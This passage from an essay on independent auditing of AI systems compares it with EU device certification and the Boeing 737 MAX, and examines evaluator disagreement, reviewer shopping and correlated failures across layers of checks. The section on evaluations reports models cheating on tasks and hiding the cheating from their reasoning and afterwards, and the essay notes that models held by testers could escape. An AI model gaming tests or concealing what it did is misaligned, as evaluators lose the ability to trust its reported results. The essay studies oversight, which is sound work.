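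That year the EU adopted a new regulation that required every notified body to apply again and meet stricter requirements for staff expertise. Manufacturers also had to get new certificates for devices already on the market. The first notified body did not qualify until January 2019, and there were only about 20 when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

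By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. At that pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. But 4,311 old certificates were due to expire in 2023 and another 17,095 in the first five months of 2024. Even if each new certificate had replaced two old ones, about 7,400 old certificates would have lapsed without a replacement.

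Doctors warned of shortages, especially of specialised devices for children, which sell in numbers too small to justify the cost of a new certificate. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, on condition that manufacturers applied in time. Many devices therefore stayed on sale for years with certificates from the system the reform was meant to replace. Many manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files, which added to the delays caused by the shortage of examiners. The number of notified bodies recovered to about 50 by 2025, still well below the old figure.

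Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products are unsafe and that examiners never reject a safe one. Lenient examiners can review all 1,000 products and catch 40% of the unsafe ones. Strict examiners have time to review only 400, but catch 90% of the unsafe ones among them.

| Arrangement | Unsafe products kept off the market | Safe products kept waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient examiners review everything | 40 | None |
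| Strict examiners review 400 at random; the rest stay on sale | 36 | None |
| Strict examiners review 400 at random; the rest must wait | 96 | 540 |
| Strict examiners review the riskiest 400, which include 70 of the unsafe ones; the rest stay on sale | 63 | None |

If products that examiners have no time to review stay on sale, strict examiners protect the public slightly less than lenient ones. Keeping unreviewed products off the market prevents far more harm but withholds 540 safe products, and the EU found that it couldn't sustain this politically. Reviewing the riskiest products first does better than strict or lenient review of randomly chosen products with the rest left on sale, but someone has to know which products are riskiest. Medical device regulators have risk classes that they built up over decades, whereas in AI the developer often makes that judgement.

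### Three ways to stretch the reviewers

The easiest way to save effort is to narrow each review. OpenAI's METR agreement covers one training run, and the Illinois audits will cover compliance with a company's own framework. A narrow review can be thorough and find a lot, as METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring shows. But a developer that helps choose the scope can steer reviewers away from its weakest area.

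Lawmakers and companies can also raise the threshold for review, so that fewer developers or models need one. The Illinois audit duty covers only the largest developers, which matches demand to the small supply of reviewers but leaves out a smaller company with an equally dangerous model. Anthropic gives the lack of established reviewers as the reason for its own narrow trigger. That reasoning is partly circular, because few people will found or join a review organisation while hardly anyone has to hire one.

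The remaining option, giving the work back to the company, saves the most effort of the three but removes the independence that made the review worthwhile. EU legislators did this openly in the AI Act, citing certifiers' limited experience with AI as a reason to let most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, at least at first. An auditor at level 1 does it less visibly by relying on the company's statements for whatever it has no time to check. Brundage and colleagues warn against delegating too much, citing the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX after the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its checking to the manufacturer.

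### More reviewers, and shared ones

Public or pooled money would free reviewers from developers' fees and, if the law gave them access, let them examine companies that don't invite them. The sums aren't large. At $1 million each, two level-2 audits a year for each of the Accord's six signatories would cost $12 million, about a sixth of METR's recent commitments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that a reviewer must also know it won't lose business over an unfavourable report, which a one-off donation can't guarantee.

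Governments could employ the reviewers themselves, as Britain does. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. The British institute's record partly eases the concern about hiring and keeping up, though few governments have tried to match its budget.

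Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors in several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. That seems wiser than a single high standard for everyone, given what happened to the notified bodies. A new organisation could start with narrow evaluations and qualify for full audits later. If accreditation opened in early 2027, auditors would have a year to qualify before the Illinois audits become compulsory. Europe's notified bodies had about 16 months between the first designation and the original deadline, which was far too little time.

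Reviewers can also share staff. Brundage and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the report and brings in specialists from other organisations, so that each firm doesn't need its own virologist or chip security expert. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, which could help members agree on common terms with developers. But a specialist who works at several competing companies learns secrets from each of them. Developers will want strict separation between assignments, and the stricter it is, the fewer companies each specialist can serve.

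None of this produces experienced people quickly, as METR found when it had money but couldn't hire. Access could change faster because a legislature can require it, as Illinois will from 2028. Until then, outside reviewers mostly depend on American frontier developers to invite them.

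## Independent reviewers who reach different answers

More reviewers would find more faults in AI systems, but they would also disagree more often. Two competent and honest reviewers can reach different verdicts on one system because they set it different tasks, put different effort into drawing out its abilities, or let it use different amounts of computation. They may also test different versions without knowing it, or judge the same result differently. A developer that decides which verdict the public sees can exploit any of these differences.

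### Three institutes test one model

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, so Singapore's error rate was nearly three times the American one. By sharing code and transcripts, the teams traced the gap to differences in how much text they let the model write while reasoning and how their software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

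On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the scores differed because the teams set up the model differently. The American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 73.3 for the British team. The lower scores may better reflect casual use. When testing for a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because a determined attacker would also put effort into the instructions.

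These teams met every week and could read each other's transcripts. Reviewers bound by separate confidentiality agreements usually can't share transcripts, so they might never explain a gap like Singapore's.

Reviewers can also reach different answers by chance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project by nine members of the same network. In one part, two models tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39. A reviewer who tries such a task once may record a success where an equally careful colleague records a failure. The choice of tasks mattered more than any setting the teams varied. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, than on the 79 easier tasks, while rewording the instructions made no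 significant difference.

### How much computation the model may use

Most tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to work through a task in steps, stop the agent after a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what happens when testers raise that limit. Its researchers tested frontier models on hacking, software, mathematics, academic and health tasks, with token budgets from low to very high. At each budget, they recorded how often a model succeeded, how reliably and efficiently it did so, and how hard a task it could solve.

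| What AISI measured | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | About 8% of tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more |
| Length of hacking task that frontier models complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, about 14 hours with 50 million |
| Software engineering benchmarks | About 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million |
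| Mathematics and academic questions | About 22% higher with up to 5 million tokens than with 1 million |
| HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Scores levelled off within the usual budget |

An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the reviewer records a failure whether the agent lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A reviewer with a limit of 10 million could honestly report that no model was able to carry out the attack.

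Newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend AISI measures in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

A higher token limit doesn't always help, however. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit hardly improved one of the two models' scores on Cybench, even though that model had used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. It had been using its tokens on approaches that didn't work.

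To find out whether a token limit affects a result, a reviewer has to raise it. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether larger ones still let the models solve harder tasks. This is expensive, since a run that uses 50 million tokens costs about 20 times as much as one that uses 2.5 million. A small nonprofit and a government institute may therefore disagree about a model because only one of them could afford longer runs.

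### Which version, and what counts as success

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that OpenAI had used a pre-release version and that the set of problems had since changed. According to Dataconomy (2025), the ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested the earlier version, said that the public version was tuned for chat and used less computation. Both figures could be right, but only Epoch's was for the model customers could use.

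Even a released model can vary from one hosting company to another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, warns that hosts may compress a model differently or limit how much text it can take in.

A single evaluator can get very different answers from one set of runs. In a review published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. R&D World reports the three resulting estimates.

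| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model can do it, so counting the attempt as either a success or a failure may be wrong. Leaving out these attempts removed most of the evidence on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement and published them all, which was more useful than choosing one.

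METR also found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had run on the same agent software. AISI also tested Sol for cheating but ranked it differently. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. METR and AISI used different tasks and their own definitions of cheating. AISI also found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning or admit it afterwards, so the count depends on how well the evaluator monitors the models.

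The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the gap between Sol and GPT-5.4 is about seven runs out of 475 and could easily be chance. But OpenAI could accurately quote the British figures as evidence that Sol cheats less than an older model, and a critic could quote METR just as accurately to dispute that.

People also disagree when they read the same transcript. In another part of the joint exercise, two agents faced 156 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Human annotators sometimes differed over whether an agent had done harm, for example when it sent someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. AI models also graded the transcripts. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.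 Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages like these are hard to interpret because two reviewers who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 100 systems and flag 20 as unsafe.

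| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B clears |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer A clears | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 systems out of 100, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 20 systems at random, both would flag a given system with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would clear it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would agree 68% of the time without examining anything. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

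kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a developer, a kappa of 0.38 here means that if reviewer A flags its system, reviewer B will clear it half the time.

Seah and colleagues don't correct their figures for chance, but a rough correction is possible. About 35% of the agents' runs passed overall. If a judge and the humans each passed 35% of runs at random, they would disagree 45.5% of the time. On that basis, a disagreement rate of 15% gives a kappa of about 0.67, and a rate of 41% gives about 0.10, barely better than guessing. The true values will differ somewhat, because pass rates varied by language and the AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans.

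Kappa measures consistency and says nothing about who is right. Two reviewers who use the same bad test can have a kappa of 1.

### Inspectors at the end of the day

Inspectors can be inconsistent even when they work from the same list of rules. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by local health inspectors, who cited an average of 2.4 violations per visit. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent on inspections that day, and also when a visit might run past the end of their usual working day. They cited more when the previous business they visited had done badly.

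Their earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), estimates the size of these effects. Each successive inspection in a day produced 3.15% fewer citations, so the fourth would produce about 9% fewer than the first. Visits that risked running late produced 5.07% fewer. Each violation at one business raised the count at the next by 1.51%. The researchers checked whether inspectors left cleaner businesses until later in the day, but this didn't explain the decline.

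Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the extra strictness after a bad visit doubled. The second change would strengthen a bias rather than remove it, but the estimate still shows how much the number of violations cited depends on something the inspected business can't see or control.

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before. Jin and Lee ruled out the explanation that the regular inspectors had grown too close to the industry.

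People who read AI transcripts for hours probably have similar lapses, though nobody seems to have measured them. Evaluators could reduce the problem with little extra work by shuffling the transcripts and having a second person score a sample without seeing the first person's scores.

### Shopping for a favourable review

Random inconsistency does limited damage if each system gets one review, but it becomes a loophole if a developer can keep trying new reviewers until one clears the system. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe system, independently of the others. The chance that four reviewers all refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one clears it is about 59%.

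| Reviewers the developer may try | Each clears an unsafe system 20% of the time | Each clears an unsafe system 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 83% | 34% |

The developer does not need to bribe or mislead anyone, and may sincerely believe the first three reviewers were wrong. The figures would be lower if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, and higher if the developer knew in advance which reviewers were lenient.

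In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph showed how easily a manufacturer could learn this. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reprints the BMJ's summary. The reporters invented a metal hip implant based on one that had been recalled worldwide. According to its file, tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. The reporters asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations.

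The design passed as acceptable for patients. The certification bodies charged between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate, and they also competed on speed and promised success rates. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and give advice on the application, which the rules forbade. A Hungarian one said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. An employee of another admitted that the bodies differed in their approach to certification.

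The reporters did not obtain 14 certificates, and they had looked for lenient certifiers, so the investigation can't show how common leniency was. A Czech body that had described itself as on the manufacturers' side later said it acted in full accordance with the law. But a manufacturer would search the same way the reporters did, and could choose from more than 70 notified bodies in Europe. A certificate from any of them gave access to the whole European market.

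### A public record of every review

Requiring developers to disclose every review would remove most of the benefit of shopping among reviewers, because a refusal would stay on the record. Suppose, as in the earlier example of certificates, that 80% of systems are safe. Reviewers clear 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent of one another.

| What a buyer knows | Chance that the system is safe |
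|---|---|
| The only reviewer cleared it | 95% |
| A reviewer cleared it, and the developer may have tried up to four | 87% |
| Three reviewers refused and the fourth cleared it | Less than 1% |
| All four reviewers cleared it | More than 99.9% |

Without disclosure, a buyer who sees one certificate and assumes there was only one review will be 95% confident when they should be 87% confident. That difference is false assurance, even if every reviewer was honest. With disclosure, the same certificate after three refusals almost proves that something is wrong. Real reviewers share methods and blind spots, so the last two figures are too extreme, but the direction is right.

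The developer would have to register each review before it starts. Otherwise, the developer could cancel a review that was going badly and never mention it. Medical journals adopted a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005 because companies had been selectively publishing trials that favoured their drugs. An entry could name the reviewer, the exact version of the model, the scope and the computation budget, and later add the result or the reason the review stopped. None of this requires publishing trade secrets. Recording the version also protects a developer that fixes a fault and returns for another review.

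Current practice falls short of this. The international network has discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, but the public can't learn of an abandoned review from a plan that only the evaluator and developer can see. NPR reports that several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing the conditions of a review and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed under the standard that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although OpenAI had agreed to five and, according to the standard, 20 are often necessary. Readers can discount SecureBio's findings accordingly. But the evaluator makes the disclosure when it publishes, so the public gets no disclosure about a review that is never published.

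Developers can also control what evaluators publish. Like the evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, METR needed permission to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had seen sensitive information. OpenAI's communications and legal staff approved the post even though it reported a record rate of cheating.

A register of signed contracts would have been empty in the fake hip case, because the reporters found out which certifiers were accommodating before they had hired any. Regulators could address this gap by having reviewers log serious enquiries as well, or by taking the choice of reviewer away from the developer.

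### What to standardise and what to leave open

Different methods find different faults, so requiring every reviewer to use the same one could miss some, even if it closed a loophole created by inconsistency. In the joint exercise, the French team changed the questions put to the AI judge and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed. The added question helps distinguish an agent that declined to do harm from one that tried and couldn't, a difference that a plain pass or fail can hide. A single compulsory method would also give developers one test to train for.

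Using varied reviewers also makes it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable verdict, if refusals count. Suppose four independent reviewers each clear an unsafe system 20% of the time. The developer has a 59% chance of success if it needs one favourable verdict, but only a 0.16% chance if it needs all four. However, if each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of safe systems, 19% of safe systems will get at least one refusal, so somebody has to examine a refusal on its merits before it blocks a release.

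Disagreements between reviewers about what a model can do are often easy to resolve. If one reviewer gets a model to carry out an attack and another doesn't, the model can carry out the attack, provided the first reviewer has ruled out cheating. The second reviewer's failure is weak evidence that it can't. Regulators could therefore act on the highest credible score. No such rule works for judgements, such as whether an agent's behaviour was harmful or a company's safeguards are adequate, and a shared method matters more for these.

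NAAIMES makes a similar distinction in its July 2026 guidance, which draws on work by institutes in ten jurisdictions. It recommends that evaluators always grade answers in a comparable way, but says they can adapt their instructions to each model when they want to know what it can do. This advice and AISI's results on computation suggest the following division.

| Part of a review | What reviewers could do now |
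|---|---|
| Grading | Use the same criteria and graders, and check AI judges against people on a sample |
| Records | Keep full logs, and state the model version, host, settings and code version |
| Computation | Test at a common set of budgets and report the score at each |
| Tuning | Refine instructions on one set of questions and report results on another |
| Uncertainty | Repeat each task and give a margin of error |
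| Drawing out abilities | Choose their own methods, and record what they tried and dropped |

The guidance covers automated tests of ability that use existing questions. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, and mostly leaves agents to other documents. Those are the areas where the evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol had the most trouble. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two reviewers could follow it exactly, get the same scores and still disagree about whether to release the model.

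Researchers have started on the less technical parts of a review. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a fixed set of interview questions, a scale for grading a developer's practices and a report template in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The trials gave early signs that the method is usable and finds real problems. They were not designed to test whether two teams would reach the same verdict, which would require both teams to review the same systems separately.

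## How separate layers miss the same fault

A stack of checks is worth much less if its layers tend to miss the same faults. Disagreement between reviewers gives someone a reason to look at a system again, but no disagreement arises when every layer makes the same mistake.

### Four layers and one shared cause

Suppose an internal team, an auditor, a board committee and a regulator each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all four will miss the same fault in one case out of 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%).

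Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects all of them, such as a misleading test result used in every layer. That cause defeats all four layers in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Each layer also misses another 9% for its own reasons, and all four miss the same fault this way in 0.09⁴, or about 0.007%, of cases. The total is just over 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 faults get through.

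Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call this way of calculating it the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each layer's misses that come from the shared cause. If n layers each miss a fraction q of faults:

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

| Layers, each missing 10% | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
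| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With β at 10%, going from four layers to eight barely reduces the joint miss rate, while halving β to 5% with four layers cuts it in half.

A weaker second reviewer can also be more useful than a better one if its misses are unrelated to the first layer's. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of faults. If the second reviewer also misses 10%, half of them for the same reasons as the first layer, 5.3% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 30%, all for unrelated reasons, 3% get past both.

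The model is popular partly because it needs only one extra number. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, it became the usual choice after IEC 61508, an international safety standard, included it. But the model assumes that the shared cause defeats every component at once, as the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*. If the cause affects only the internal team and the auditor, and the board and regulator judge independently, the joint rate in the example is about 0.02% rather than 1%. Nuclear engineers have more detailed models for partial failures, and decades of plant records to estimate their parameters from. AI governance has no such records, so nobody knows β for any real stack.

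The formula also leaves out differences in how hard faults are to find. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and each layer misses 91% of the hard faults and 1% of the easy ones. Each layer still misses 10% of faults overall, but all four miss 0.91⁴, or 69%, of the hard ones, which is about 7% of all faults. This can happen even if the layers share no data, staff or methods.

John Downer, who studies how regulators judge complex technology, gives a physical example in *When Failure is an Option* (2009). A 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, whoever designed it. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

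Engineers try to prevent joint failures by building the main system and its backup differently. Downer reports that experiments show this is safer than using identical copies, but less safe than it would be if the two systems failed independently.

### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that adding security forces can make nuclear facilities less secure. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

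A new safeguard can interact dangerously with the rest of the system in ways nobody planned. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

Downer illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical, very unreliable plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is 2.8%. With four, it is 3.9%, because the lower risk of losing all the engines doesn't make up for the higher risk of an explosion. Boeing used the same kind of analysis, with much smaller probabilities, when it chose two engines for the 777.

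Outside testing of AI carries a similar risk, because each additional tester who holds a model with weakened safeguards adds a place from which it could escape or be stolen. Outside testing can still be worthwhile, but this is a reason to count the testers' security as part of the system's risk.

Sagan also argues that people who know about a backup rely on it, which he calls social shirking. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 10% of faults, but four reviewers who count on each other each miss 60%. Even if their misses are independent, 13% of faults would get past all four, so the public would be safer with the one careful reviewer. Four reviewers do worse than one only if each misses more than about 56% of faults, so the shirking has to be severe, though milder shirking still removes most of the benefit of having four.

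The people running the system may also take more risk because they feel protected. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's two examples. Child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its boosters wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold stiffened both seals. Other writers blame schedule pressure, or NASA's habit of accepting a known problem that had not yet caused a disaster, and all of these explanations could be partly right.

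Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a simple security force whose managers keep adding guards. The results support two of Sagan's three arguments, including the one about shared failures. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but not how common they are.

Aviation, which uses backups for almost everything, is the best evidence against pessimism about added safeguards. A study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reported by MIT News, found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, and the annual rate of improvement did not slow, according to Fortune (2025). This record would be hard to explain if added safeguards usually backfired.

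Downer argues that new airliners owe their safety more to regulators' insistence that they closely resemble older ones, whose faults are known from long and painful experience, than to backups. Dulac and colleagues add that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or keep parts of the system from affecting each other. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep planes far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. An AI developer could similarly test dangerous models on computers with no route to the internet, a barrier that would work even if everyone had misjudged the model.

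The 2018–2022 figure includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Many layers of review had approved that plane, partly because it resembled its predecessors.

### The hazard rating on the 737 MAX

US regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the plane handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

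Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure must be expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. That rating allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours and doesn't require a second sensor.

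In another analysis, Boeing found that the failure of an angle sensor could be catastrophic, but judged this unlikely enough to accept. The Columbian reports that Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, never had to review it.

In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger. It could act at low speeds and move the tail by about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It could also act repeatedly, because it reset after the pilots corrected it. Two activations without a correction could move the tail about as far as it would go. Boeing concluded in its revised assessment that a false activation would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing expected pilots to react faster and didn't raise the rating.

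Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff who took part in test flights knew about the change, but the engineers who certified the plane and the officials who approved pilot training told investigators they did not, Courthouse News reports. Boeing had asked the training officials if it could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing how strong the system had become.

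### Why the FAA let Boeing check Boeing

American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries and manages their careers. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

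The FAA had practical reasons for this. Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than anyone else, and aviation had become much safer during decades of delegation. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA's own engineers were also supposed to focus on the riskiest systems, and MCAS was not rated as one of them. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA first kept the review of MCAS for itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

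After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an international panel of aviation authorities, whose findings appeared as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found too few FAA specialists on the project and evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who acted for the FAA. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted, although different people had checked different parts of it.

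Foreign regulators mostly relied on the FAA. Under agreements between aviation authorities, the country where a plane is designed certifies it, and other countries validate the certificate, usually concentrating on points where their rules differ. This saves years of duplicated work, but it meant that approval from three countries gave an airline little more evidence that the MAX was safe than the FAA's approval alone.

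### Two crashes, one assumption

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash, when some of them first fully understood how it worked.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which Boeing hoped to finish by 12 April 2019. Until then, pilots were to use an existing procedure if the tail moved by itself. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the unfixed design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

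Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. According to Ethiopian investigators, the pilots at first followed the procedure and switched off the motor that moves the tail, but they could not then move the tail by hand. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

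| Layer | What went wrong | How it affected the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: the hazard rating | Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds | One sensor was enough, and MCAS looked like a low priority for the FAA |
| Reassessment after the 2016 change | Boeing kept the rating and did not send the FAA the new details | FAA engineers judged a weaker version of MCAS |
| Certification | The FAA delegated the final approval, and nobody assessed MCAS as a whole | The MAX got its certificate in March 2017 |
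| Approval of pilot training | FAA officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual | The pilots whose quick reaction justified the rating didn't know that MCAS existed |
| Foreign validation | Other authorities relied on the FAA's certificate | The MAX flew around the world |
| Review after the first crash | The FAA again relied on pilots to correct the fault | The MAX was still flying in March 2019 |

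The assumption about pilots appears at the start and the end of this chain. Another layer of reviewers reading the same documents would probably have accepted it too.

Investigators disagreed about how much the rules were to blame. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, blames management failures at Boeing and the FAA, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to Boeing. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the plane complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were broken. The committee's senior Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind it needed another look, according to AJOT. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, agreed that the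 FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but also found that the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough.

Deception explains part of the failure. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training officials about MCAS and agreeing to pay $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year. Some FAA staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but the information did not reach their colleagues, so honesty alone might not have prevented the failure.

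### What the 2020 reform changed

President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 27 December 2020. Several of its provisions address the failures described above. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer that interferes with their work.

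The Act kept delegation, which was probably unavoidable given the FAA's staffing, but it is less clear whether the FAA can check Boeing's assumptions independently. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure had already failed twice. Yet while the FAA was retesting the MAX, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of that reaction time, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation based on whistleblower accounts.

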